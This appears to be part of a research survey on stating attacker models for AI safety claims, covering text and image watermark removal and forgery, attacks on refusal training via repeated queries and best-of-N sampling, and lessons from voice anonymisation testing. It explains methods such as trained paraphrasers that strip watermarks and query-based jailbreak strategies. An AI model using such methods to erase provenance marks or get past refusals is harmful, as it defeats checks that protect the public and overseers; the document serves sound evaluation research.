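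Shankar and colleagues set a stricter standard. They accept suppression as a defence against people who try to extract copyrighted text, but consider true forgetting the minimum for dangerous knowledge. That seems right for models with public weights. For a hosted model that only its developer can fine-tune, suppression may be enough if it withstands rephrased questions and jailbreaks. The developer should then describe the knowledge as suppressed and compare the method with refusal training and filters, which serve the same purpose.

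A narrow threat model also has to remain accurate for as long as people rely on it. If the company later sells fine-tuning, its customers can try relearning. If it publishes the weights, or somebody steals them, an attacker can train the model for as long as they like.

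## Watermarks on AI-generated text and images

Someone who attacks a watermark usually already has the text and wants to hide where it came from, whereas someone who attacks refusal training or unlearning wants text that the model is supposed to withhold. Other attackers want to put the watermark on something the model never wrote.

### Counting favoured words

One well-known text watermark, designed by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, makes a model lean towards certain words. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, describe how it works. Before the model picks a word, the software feeds a secret key and the preceding words into a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking but repeatable number. That number determines which part of the vocabulary the software favours at this position. (The scheme actually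 works with tokens, but words are easier to follow.)

The software then adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's score for each favoured word, which multiplies the odds of choosing a favoured word by e^δ. If favoured words started with a 50% share of the probability, a bonus of 0.85 would raise it to 70%. The bonus makes little difference where only one word fits. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Factual passages and code leave the model fewer choices, so they carry a weaker mark.

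Anyone with the key can work out which words the software favoured at each position and count them. For a text of T words, of which g are favoured, the detector computes

$$z=\frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

where γ is the share of the vocabulary that the software favours each time. Text written without the key should contain about γT favoured words, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number.

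Without a watermark, a 200-word text with γ = 0.5 would have about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7. If it has 140, z is about 5.7. A detector with a threshold of 4 would flag this text, and would flag about one in 30,000 unmarked texts by mistake. If someone then rewrites the text and 112 favoured words remain, z drops to about 1.7 and the detector no longer flags it.

In the rewritten text, 56% of the words are still favoured ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a text of 1,200 words, the same share would give a z-score of about 4.2, which is high enough to detect the watermark. Watermarks are therefore much easier to remove from short texts than from long ones.

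Claude's watermark does not favour particular words, because it changes only the source of the model's random choices. Its detector checks whether the choices in a text fit the key.

### Removal and forgery

An attacker can remove a mark without knowing anything about the key. In the 200-word example, 70% of the words are favoured, and a word chosen without the key has a 50% chance of being favoured. Each replacement therefore lowers the count by 0.2 on average. The attacker has to bring it from 140 down to 128, which takes about 60 replacements. An attacker with the key can pick out favoured words and swap them for others, so 12 replacements are enough. (This assumes that a replacement leaves the favoured words at other positions unchanged. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme it also changes them at the next position or positions, which helps the attacker without the key.)

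Random changes almost never forge a watermark. A forger needs at least 129 favoured words out of 200, and someone who chooses words without the key gets that many about once in 30,000 tries. The forger therefore has to learn something about which words the key favours.

One way to attack a text watermark is to collect a large amount of marked text and look for words that appear too often. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have used this approach both to forge watermarks and to remove them. It depends on the watermark favoring the same words from one text to the next, so it doesn't apply to watermarks that leave the average word probabilities unchanged.

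Some designs make one attack harder but another easier. The Unigram scheme favours the same words at every position, so replacing one word cannot change whether the others count as favoured. But an attacker can learn a fixed list more easily from samples.

Someone may be able to make another person's essay look machine-written without forging a watermark, by having Claude translate it. The translation carries a genuine watermark because Claude chose every word, even though the ideas are the other person's. Anthropic therefore says that a detected watermark does not fully prove where a text came from.

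### Five tiers, and where they overlap

| Attacker | Removing a mark | Forging one |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the mark | May destroy it by accident, for example by translating the text | Has no reason to try |
| Aware of the mark but not the method | Can paraphrase and hope | Can get a genuine mark by having the model rewrite the text |
| Knows the method but not the key | Can practise on text marked with other keys | Can try to infer the model's preferences from many marked texts |
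| Can query the detector | Can check whether an attempt worked | Can check whether an attempt worked |
| Knows the key | Can change only the words that count | Can mark any text |

The fourth attacker doesn't always know more than the third. *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who know nothing about the watermarking method but can send the detector a limited number of queries. They used the answers to choose which parts of a text to alter, and the attack worked well against five watermarking schemes. Access to the detector is therefore better stated separately from knowledge of the method.

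*Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2025) distinguishes access to the provider's model, access to its detector, and knowledge of the method. It calls an attacker who cannot use the model "no-box" and one who can send it prompts "black-box". *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses "black box" for an attacker who has only the marked text. A reader who compared only the labels would think that Cheng and colleagues tested a stronger attacker than they did.

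### When a weak attacker is enough

Diaa, Aremu and Lukas tested attackers who knew the watermarking method but not the key, and who couldn't use the provider's model or detector. Such attackers can invent their own keys, watermark text with them and train a small language model to remove the watermarks by paraphrasing. If the paraphraser works for most keys, it will probably work for the provider's key too.

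These attacks evaded detection at least 96.6% of the time against four watermarks. Training took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and cost under $10. Each paraphraser still succeeded at least 94.3% of the time on watermarks it had not been trained against. The researchers suggest that the attacks carry over because all four watermarks work on individual tokens.

A separate test on the Exp watermark measured how much each improvement strengthened the attack. The provider's model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and the detector allowed false alarms on 1% of unmarked texts.

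| Attack | Evaded detection |
|---|---|
| Contractions, swapped words or synonyms | Below 20% |
| Paraphrase by an ordinary small model | 61.8% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 86.1% |
| Paraphrase by a model trained against a different watermark | 90.9–97.6% |
| Paraphrase by a model trained against Exp | 97.3% |

The largest gain came from paraphrasing the text instead of swapping words. Practice on some watermark added a good deal more, but it hardly mattered whether it was the right one. (The last row used a different small model from the row above, so the comparison is not exact.)

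Cheng and colleagues assumed an attacker with even less knowledge, who had only the marked text and no access to the algorithm, the key or the detector. The attack relies on the fact that text watermarks are generally placed where the model had a free choice of words. Its largest version removed seven recent watermarks in 98.8% to 100% of cases, and its smallest, which used a three-billion-parameter model, in 75.0% to 99.8%. At the reported price of $0.88 per million tokens, removing the watermark from a text of the length they tested would cost about a fiftieth of a cent.

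Those texts were only 230 tokens long and came from a fairly weak model with 1.3 billion parameters. On one watermark with a detection threshold of 4, the average z-score was 0.12 for human writing, 3.75 for plainly paraphrased text, and 1.85 for text after the full attack. A short text with a score of 1.85 escapes detection, but a longer text with the same share of favoured words would score higher and might be detected.

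Both studies also relied on automatic measures of text quality. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas acknowledge that a language model's assessment of quality is noisy and may not match human judgement.

If an attacker who knows almost nothing about a watermark can remove it nearly every time, better-informed attackers can't succeed much more often. Testing them can still show how much of the text an attacker has to change, whether the attack works on long texts, and whether the attacker can forge the watermark. These tests also become useful once a watermark withstands the weaker attackers.

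### A watermark on meaning

Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum tested watermarks based on the meaning of whole sentences. A program turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the secret key selects regions of the space of possible meanings. The model drafts several versions of its next sentence and keeps one that falls in a selected region. The detector counts the sentences that fall in selected regions and computes z with the same formula. A reworded sentence should mean roughly the same thing, so it should stay in the same region.

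An attacker can also reorder, split or merge sentences, which earlier tests had mostly left out. The researchers built an attack that can make these changes, and a watermark, k-SwordStamp, that depends less on the order and boundaries of sentences. An attack counted as successful only if it evaded the detector and scored at least 90% for preserving the content. The table compares k-SwordStamp with k-SemStamp, the scheme it extends.

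| Attacker | k-SemStamp | k-SwordStamp |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases sentence by sentence | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| Paraphrases the whole text | 30.3% | 4.5% |
| Knows the method but not the key | 33.3% | 10.8% |
| Also has the key and the detector | 65.5% | 39.7% |

The two schemes look almost equally good in the sentence-by-sentence test but differ greatly when an attacker paraphrases the whole text, although this attacker knows no more about the watermark than the first. Knowing the method helps an attacker more against k-SwordStamp, more than doubling the success rate.

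The figure in the last row is surprisingly low for an attacker who has the key. With the largest budget, this attacker evaded k-SwordStamp on 85.4% of texts, but fewer than half of those rewrites preserved enough of the content. Neither this attacker nor the one without the key checked quality while choosing a rewrite, and an attacker that did might do better.

These figures are for a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human texts, which would be far too many for a university checking essays. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the attacker who knows the method but not the key succeeds against k-SwordStamp 20.6% of the time. The tests used only English news text of up to 256 tokens.

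k-SwordStamp has costs for the provider too. The model has to draft about 107 candidates for each sentence, compared with 5 for k-SemStamp, and its score for writing quality falls from 80.6% to 76.2%.

### A watermark that carries a message

Guo and colleagues' watermark, PURA, hides a short message in the text, such as the user who requested it or the model version that wrote it. Their first attacker, TM0, edits the text without regard to the watermark. The second, TM1, knows the full method but has neither the key nor feedback from the detector. The researchers hid 18 bits in 200 tokens and switched off error correction to see how much of the signal survived.

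| Attack | Tier | Bits read correctly | Whole message recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing 10% of tokens | TM0 | 98.4% | 84.8% |
| General paraphrase | TM0 | 90.8% | 37.8% |
| Four targeted rewriting attacks | TM1 | 78.2–85.2% | 8.7–22.7% |

Knowledge explains only part of the difference between the tiers. The TM1 group includes Cheng and colleagues' attack, which requires no knowledge of the method and cut recovery to 14.5%. The strongest attack, from Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, cut it to 8.7%. A developer who tested only the attacks labelled TM0 would have missed Cheng and colleagues' attack, even though a TM0 attacker could easily run it.

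Recovery improves greatly with length. In texts of 5,000 tokens, more than 98% of bits survived all four targeted attacks. Guo and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance of misreading a bit:

$$P(\text{error})\le e^{-n\Gamma^2/2}$$

Here n is the number of tokens that carry evidence about the bit, and Γ is a lower limit on how strongly they support its correct value on average, where 1 is the maximum. If we use the measured averages as Γ, its value is about 0.47 after 10% of tokens are randomly replaced and 0.13 after the strongest attack. To guarantee an error rate below 1%, the detector would then need about 41 tokens per bit in the first case and 545 in the second.

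The bound applies only while the evidence favours the correct value on average. None of the tested attacks reversed this, but the researchers concede that an attacker who collected many marked texts might be able to.

The two papers measure watermark survival differently, so their results can't be ranked. An attacker who leaves 80% of PURA's bits readable has probably destroyed the message, though the remaining bits may still narrow down a list of suspects. k-SwordStamp carries no message, so its detector only has to decide whether the mark is there.

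### Can any watermark withstand every attack?

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that, under three assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without significantly lowering the text's quality. The first two are that the attacker can tell whether a text is still good and can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping it good. The third is that repeated changes of this kind lead fairly quickly from any good text to almost any other.

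The attacker repeatedly changes the text and undoes any change that spoils it. Eventually the result hardly depends on the original text. Since the attacker never used the key, the final text is no more related to the key than text written by somebody else. A detector that still flagged the final text would also flag a great deal of unmarked text.

This attacker needs no knowledge of the method, the key or the detector, so keeping the method secret would not help. The proof does assume that the attacker has skill and a sufficient budget.

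The third assumption is the easiest to dispute. Some questions have few good answers, and small changes may not lead from one to another without passing through bad ones. A good text may also be useless to the attacker if its meaning has changed. Cheng and colleagues object that the procedure is not guaranteed to preserve meaning and takes a lot of time and computing power.

The theorem is consistent with the low success rates against k-SwordStamp. In those tests, the attackers without the key had a limited budget and couldn't judge quality as they went. They also used a weaker language model than the provider's, because someone with an equally good unmarked model could write the text with that instead. A watermark can therefore be worth having against particular attackers even if no watermark can stop all attackers.

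### Images

*Erasing the Invisible*, a competition at NeurIPS 2024, tested attacks on image watermarks at two levels of attacker knowledge. Entrants in the "beige-box" track knew which watermarking method they faced, while those in the "black-box" track did not. The winning team reported removing more than 95% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images. Hiding the method evidently does not make an image watermark safe from skilled attackers, though most people who repost an image are not trying to remove its watermark.

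### What the EU requires

According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the EU's code of practice applies the AI Act's robustness requirement to both typical processing and malicious attempts to remove or alter a mark. The code is voluntary, but about 190 organisations had signed it by August 2026, when Anthropic described its own watermark. Signatories also promise not to offer or advertise tools for getting around the marks.

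Until there are recognised benchmarks for watermark robustness, the European Commission's code lets providers rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities can review. The choice of attack can determine the result. For example, the Exp watermark would look robust against word swaps, which removed it less than 20% of the time, but nearly useless against a trained paraphraser.

For images, audio and video, the code normally requires both digitally signed metadata and a watermark in the content itself. The signature is hard to forge without the provider's private key, but taking a screenshot removes it. The watermark is harder to remove from a picture, but it lacks the signature's protection against forgery.

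Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark as the only layer of protection, even though text is the kind of content that an attacker can most easily remove marks from. The code requires a watermark on any text longer than 200 tokens, but notes that detection may be less reliable near that length than on very long texts.

The code also affects which attackers a provider will face. If the public may see the marked content, the provider must normally offer them a free detector. For images, an attacker can therefore normally query the detector. Providers may restrict text detectors to verified experts until more reliable ones exist, and they must protect access to any detector whose uncontrolled use could weaken the mark.

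Anthropic currently offers its text detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to some businesses that need it to comply with the law. This makes it harder for attackers to check whether they have removed a watermark, and for a student accused of using Claude to check their own text. Anthropic plans to widen access over time, and evaluators will then need to repeat any tests that assume the attacker has no detector.

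## What carries over from voice anonymisation to AI safeguards

The attackers in voice research have close counterparts for watermarks and looser ones for refusal training and unlearning.

| Voice attacker | Refusal training | Unlearning | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Copies old prompts | Asks the benchmark's questions as written | Edits or translates the text, unaware of the mark |
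| Lazy-informed | Runs a ready-made automated attack | Rephrases the questions or tries known jailbreaks | Runs an ordinary paraphraser |
| Semi-informed | Develops an attack on their own copy of the system | Tunes prompts on their own copy of the unlearned model | Trains a paraphraser on text marked with their own keys |
| Informed | **No counterpart** | **No counterpart** | Has the key |
| **No counterpart** | Adjusts to the live system's refusals | Adjusts to the live model's answers | Queries the detector |
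| **No counterpart** | Retrains the model | Retrains the model | Runs the model without the watermarking step |

Refusal training and unlearning have no informed attacker because they make no secret random choice for each request that someone with the weights would still need to learn. The last two rows have no voice counterpart because an attacker can practise on a copy of the anonymiser but cannot use it to change a recording that has already been published.

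### The argument from analogy

The case for borrowing the voice researchers' method has four premises:

1. Stronger attackers exposed voice anonymisers that had looked safe in weaker tests.
2. They could do so because the methods were public and attackers could practise on their own copies.
3. Attackers of AI safeguards are in a similar position.
4. No difference between the two fields cancels the benefit of grading attackers.

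The VoicePrivacy results leave little doubt that stronger attackers exposed weak anonymisers. Nasr and colleagues showed directly, using twelve defences, that weak tests also mislead AI developers, so the analogy with voice anonymisation is more useful for deciding how to design better tests.

The description "a public method with hidden random choices" fits watermarks best. Attackers who knew the method but not the key could train on keys of their own, much as a semi-informed voice attacker trains on other people's anonymised speech. But an anonymiser can draw a new target voice for every recording, whereas a watermark's detector needs the key, so a provider will probably use one key for many texts, which an attacker can collect and search for patterns. The roles are also partly reversed, because someone removing a watermark is erasing a faint trace, as the anonymiser does, and the detector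 is looking for one, as the voice attacker's recogniser does. The tiers in the table therefore match attackers by what they know rather than what they do.

Attackers can practise freely on an open-weight model. With a hosted model, they may have to practise on a substitute, and the attacks they develop may not work on the hosted model. Malicious web pages that work against one agent usually work against others, but few of the jailbreaks that Bayoumi and colleagues moved from one small model to another still worked. The premise about practice therefore holds for a hosted model only if attacks transfer to it, so testers have to measure whether they do.

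### An attacker who can ask questions

Someone attacking a chatbot can learn from its replies. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure how many bits of information each reply gives about what the attacker wants to know, such as whether a prompt will trigger a refusal. If a reply gives I bits on average and the attacker will accept an error rate of ε, the number of queries n must satisfy

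$$n\ge\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

Halving the information in each reply doubles the minimum number of queries an attacker needs, as does cutting the acceptable error rate from 10% to 1%. In experiments on seven language models, attacks took about 1,000 queries when the attacker saw only the answers, about 100 when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they could read the model's full reasoning.

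The voice tiers leave out how many queries an attacker can send and what the replies contain, because neither matters for a finished recording. A tester who copied the tiers unchanged would miss much of what makes a chatbot easy or hard to attack.

### Shared data and a fixed aim

Voice anonymisation results are unusually easy to compare. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) scores 28 entries and four baselines on the same test recordings with the same measure. The scores still depend on more than the anonymiser. *Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation* (Šterns, Bäckstrom and colleagues, 2026) treats each score as the result of testing one defence against one attacker on one dataset.

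Research on refusals has no comparable standard. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound because the rates measure different things. They say a threat model has to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, and that testers have to combine repeated tries in the same way. A jailbreak that succeeds on 65% of requests may be no better than one that succeeds on 40% if the first was allowed fifty tries per request and the second only one. The researchers liken such comparisons to a medical study that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

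Agreeing on a standard is also harder for refusals. A voice attacker always wants to know who is speaking, and the test data contain the right answer. A chatbot's attacker may want malware, a poison or a fraudulent email, and each needs its own definition of success. Multiple-choice unlearning benchmarks and tests of whether a watermark survives are closer to the voice tests. A shared test for refusals would probably have to be a set of tests, one for each kind of harm.

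### What a developer can take back

Nobody can recall published recordings, so people who had shared speech anonymised with B5 could do nothing when Arefeen and colleagues built a stronger attack on it. Released model weights and published text have the same problem, since a provider can't recall the weights or add a stronger watermark to copies of the text that other people hold.

Test results for a hosted model may soon be out of date because the company can patch the model, which may fix a weakness the test found or weaken something else. Voice anonymisation research offers little guidance on this problem because the defences it studies don't change after an attack begins.

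The reason for grading attackers still holds despite these differences, but the grades have to cover queries, retraining and the chance of a patch, which the voice tiers were not designed to describe.

### When an average hides the danger

The equal error rate (EER) pools everyone's scores and also gives misses and false matches equal weight. But a real attacker may accept missing most recordings if the few matches they make are reliable.

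*VoxGuard* (Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) compared two attackers who had 30 reference recordings of each speaker and a recogniser fine-tuned on anonymised speech. The first attacker compared each published utterance with the average of the 30 recordings' embeddings, and the second compared it with the most similar one. Their equal error rates were 36.3% and 35.1%, so they look equally weak. At a threshold where only one in 10,000 different-speaker pairs produced a false match, the first attacker found 0.18% of the true matches and the second found 18.8%.

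Suppose 50 of 10,000 published utterances are Anna's. At this threshold of one false match in 10,000, the second attacker would find about nine of hers and wrongly flag about one other, while the first would probably find none. The exact figures are uncertain because the test had only about 50,000 different-speaker pairs, so the threshold depended on about five false matches. But the gap was almost as striking at one false match in 1,000 (1.2% for the first attacker against 19.3% for the second). At the stricter threshold, the gap would have been hard to detect with the standard VoicePrivacy test, which has 20,653 different-speaker pairs according to Tomashenko and colleagues, so the threshold would have depended on about two false matches.

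The EER also doesn't reflect how many people the attacker has to choose from. Vauquier and colleagues measured linkability, which is how often the right person is the closest match. With one recording per speaker, their strongest attacker correctly linked 77% of anonymised recordings among 20 people and 21% among 10,000, while the EER barely changed. Guessing would give 5% and 0.01%.

### Similarity rank and local information disclosure

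*Similarity rank disclosure* measures how much an attacker learns from a ranked list of suspects. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (2025) introduced the measure, and Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, applied it to the seven anonymisers from the Attacker Challenge. For each altered recording, they ranked 40 speakers by similarity and noted the position of the right one. If the right speaker comes in position j with probability γⱼ, then the disclosure in bits is

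$$\epsilon_j=\log_2(N\gamma_j)$$

where N is the number of speakers. With perfect anonymisation, every position has a probability of 1/40 and the disclosure is zero. Each further bit doubles the attacker's chance of being right.

The table gives some of the results. The attacker retrained the recogniser on anonymised speech, except in the first row.

| Speech | EER | Right speaker ranked first | Largest disclosure |
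|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.6% | 56.6% | 4.50 bits |
| B4 | 30.3% | 12.4% | 2.30 bits |
| T12-5 | 33.2% | 5.4% | 1.32 bits |
| T8-5 | 40.9% | 4.6% | 0.88 bits |
| T10-2 | 40.8% | 69.4% | 4.79 bits |

T8-5 and T10-2 have almost the same EER, yet the attacker identified speakers 15 times as often from T10-2's output as from T8-5's. The new measure only partly explains why this difference came to light, because Chandra and colleagues also changed the data by pooling the reference and test recordings before ranking the speakers. They suspect that T10-2 had left the voices in the reference recordings effectively unprotected, which would make them a poor match for the altered test recordings and raise the EER. A better attacker had also exposed T10-2's weakness using the EER alone. The researchers warn that any measure will overstate privacy if the attack is weak.

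The "largest disclosure" is the largest for any position in the ranking, not for any person, so it can still hide one badly exposed speaker. In their July 2026 study, Šterns and colleagues look at single utterances instead. Their measure, *local information disclosure*, converts the similarity scores for one utterance into the attacker's confidence in each suspect and expresses the loss of privacy in bits. Some of the best systems from 2024 had EERs of about 48%, close to the ideal 50%, but still disclosed up to one bit for a single utterance.

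One bit of information doubles the attacker's chance of a correct guess. With two suspects, the chance rises from 50% to 100%, with 40 from 2.5% to 5%, and with 10,000 from 0.01% to 0.02%. A figure in bits is therefore little use for judging the danger unless the tester also gives the number of suspects. The result is good evidence that a nearly perfect EER doesn't guarantee that every utterance is safe, but it doesn't show that an attacker could name the speaker.

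### Worst-case measures for refusals

An average attack success rate can hide the same kind of problem. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models without any jailbreak. They first took each model's most predictable answer to each question, then sampled 10,000 answers per question. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully in the first test and 74.0% at least once in the second. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate as Llama-3.1-8B in the first test but reached 63.9% in the second. The attacker in this setting only repeats the question and needs no knowledge of the defence.

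The closest equivalent of a per-utterance measure is the probability of a harmful answer to each question. Sampling 10,000 answers every time is expensive, so Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal states to make harmful answers more common and then correct for the change:

$$\hat Q=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here k is the number of answers sampled from the altered model, and h is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction compares the answer's probability under the original model, p, with its probability under the altered model, q. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, so developers can use it on their own models but most outside testers can't use it on hosted models.

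The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One randomly changed letters and capitals, and the other used ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial text. The random changes worked less often on the first try but were ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

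Such measures require a very accurate judge, whether human or automated. If a tester samples 10,000 answers to each question, an automated judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions, even if every answer is harmless. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, switching judges changed the success rate after 1,000 tries from 97.6% to 88.0%. A tester should therefore have people check the rare answers that decide the result.

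A yes-or-no judge can also miss information that an attacker pieces together from several harmless-looking answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring how far the replies raise the attacker's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question:

$$\text{leakage}=p_{\text{after}}\log_2\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

If the attacker's belief rises from 25% to 90%, the leakage is about 1.7 bits. The factor in front of the logarithm gives little weight to changes that leave the attacker unsure. A rise from 10% to 90% scores 2.9 bits, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, which is also ninefold, scores only 0.03.

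This measure is the most similar to local information disclosure, since both measure what the attacker learned rather than whether an answer was unacceptable. It works for multiple-choice questions, where testers know the right answer. For many harmful requests, such as requests for malware, testers can't list every answer that would work, so the practical equivalent is the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once in a stated number of tries.

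The weight given to the worst case should depend on the harm. One correct set of instructions for a weapon may be all an attacker needs, so a good average over many requests offers little reassurance. The average is more useful for spam, where the damage grows with the number of messages.

### Which practices to borrow

AI developers could adopt several practices from voice anonymisation unchanged. They can test a safeguard against a series of attackers and publish the result for each, invite outsiders to compete at breaking it, and judge it by the most successful attack. They can also list exactly what the attacker receives, as the organisers of the Attacker Challenge did. When voice researchers publish their raw similarity scores, others can calculate new measures later without repeating the attack. Chatbot testers can do the same by keeping the replies as well as the percentages, though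 harmful replies may have to stay private.

The standard semi-informed attacker needs some changes to suit AI safeguards. For watermarks, the tester only has to specify whether the attacker can query the detector. For refusals, the tester also has to state how many tries the attacker gets, and for unlearning, how much training and data the attacker can use. Shared test sets would also help, provided each covers one kind of harm and everyone uses the same definition of success.

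The informed attacker is not useful in tests of refusal training or unlearning, and a single ranking of all safeguards would make little sense. Refusal tests also have no equivalent of the EER's 50% chance level. Their best possible result is zero successful attacks, and even if 10,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about three in 10,000.

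## How to state the attacker in a safety claim

Several organisations have published formats for describing attackers. Together, these formats cover most of what a claim about refusals, unlearning or watermarks needs to state about the attacker, but none covers all of it.

### Existing formats

Rahman, Larson and colleagues (2024) designed the *Scenario of Use Scheme* for medical recordings of speech. Researchers using it record the attacker's objective (what they want to find out), opportunity (what they can reach, and what they know about the protection) and additional resources (other knowledge, data and computing power). The scheme has the same three entries for the protector, whose objective has two parts because the altered recording must still be useful to a doctor.

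In the researchers' example, the protector wanted to hide speakers' gender but keep signs of Parkinson's disease detectable. Small alterations to the recordings cut a gender classifier's accuracy from 87.7% to 57.5% and a diagnosis classifier's from 87.7% to 81.0%. But according to the entry under the protector's opportunity, the protector had a copy of the classifier that the attacker would use, so the gender result needs caution. An attacker who retrained that classifier on altered recordings might have identified gender much more accurately.

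Three of the four researchers used the scheme again in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026). They call their attack scenario "more challenging" than the one in VoicePrivacy. The completed scheme makes clear that the scenario is harder for the attacker, who doesn't have the anonymiser. Without the scheme, a reader could take the phrase to mean a stronger attacker. The scheme has no entries for the number of attempts, the stopping rule or the date.

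Common Criteria, an international system for certifying the security of products such as smartcards, rates an attack in more detail. Evaluators calculate its "attack potential" by adding points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to access the product and equipment it requires. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists 19 points for time if an attack takes more than six months and 1 point if it takes less than a week. Expertise scores at most 8 points and knowledge of the product at most 11.

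A single total can hide differences between attackers that call for different defenses. If opportunity and equipment add no points, a layman who needs more than six months and only public information scores 19. Several experts who need less than a week and critical secret information score 20. A developer might stop the layman by suspending accounts, but would have to guard the secret information to stop the experts.

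Adding up points also works poorly for attacks with several parts. O'Donoghue describes an attack that combined four vulnerabilities to take control of the protected area of a phone's processor, though each scored only 6 to 8 points for the work of finding it. An attack on a chatbot may likewise need one trick to get past the refusal training and another to get past the filter.

Under the current evaluation manual, Common Criteria (2022), evaluators only have to test for attacks up to the level that the product is claimed to withstand. If they find a harder attack that works, the product still passes, but they must report the attack as a "residual vulnerability".

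RAND, a US research organisation, instead describes whole groups of attackers. In 2024 it published five levels for people trying to steal a model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the levels unchanged and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

| Level | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
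| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and state support | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The levels leave out what the attacker knows about the defence. OC3 also groups criminal gangs with insiders, because defending against either requires a similar investment. But for a test of safeguards, they are very different. A disgruntled employee may have the weights and almost no money, while a gang may have a million dollars and an ordinary account.

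The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, last updated in March 2025, classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The stage is worth stating because tampering with training data requires different access from writing prompts. The taxonomy gives people a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't provide a form for reporting a test.

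The AI Security Institute's principles come closest to a complete procedure. They have five steps: state what the safeguards must prevent, list the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular retests, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The principles do not cover protecting the model from theft.

### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

Most test reports don't indicate how much harm a safeguard prevents. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include AISI staff, shows how a hypothetical developer could estimate this. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

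The developer first pays a red team to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how long this takes. Let Q be the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past them. The model then assumes

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where p is the chance of causing the harm after a given time, with safeguards (post) and without them (pre). Suppose that a novice makes five requests a day and needs 100, which takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, the novice's chance of success after 50 days is what it would otherwise have been after 20.

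The benefit of the safeguards depends on how many people give up. If 60% of novices would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 50, safeguards that extend the work from 20 days to 50 will make most novices give up before they finish, even though every request can eventually succeed. The developer multiplies the resulting average chance of success by the expected number of attempts per year and the damage from each success, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI model to get the risk that the model adds.

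Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is also hard to use when a few requests are enough to do serious harm, because a novice may succeed before the extra time has any effect. But it explains why a tester should report hours as well as success rates.

### Ten fields

Together, the formats and the test results suggest that a claim should state ten things: the attacker's goal, what they know about the defence, what stays secret, their access, their side information, their skill, their budget, the success criterion, the stopping rule and the date.

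A safety claim needs separate fields for what the attacker knows and what must stay secret, because readers can't tell from "the attacker knows the design" which facts the developer is relying on to stay hidden. Side information is about the target or the task rather than the defence. A chatbot user's side information might be a half-finished piece of malware.

Anyone stating an attacker's budget should specify whether it includes the cost of inventing the attack. RAND points out that state hackers reuse their tools, so the cost of one more attack is far below the cost of developing the first. If an expert spends $10,000 on a jailbreak that then works on 1,000 requests, the jailbreak costs $10 per request.

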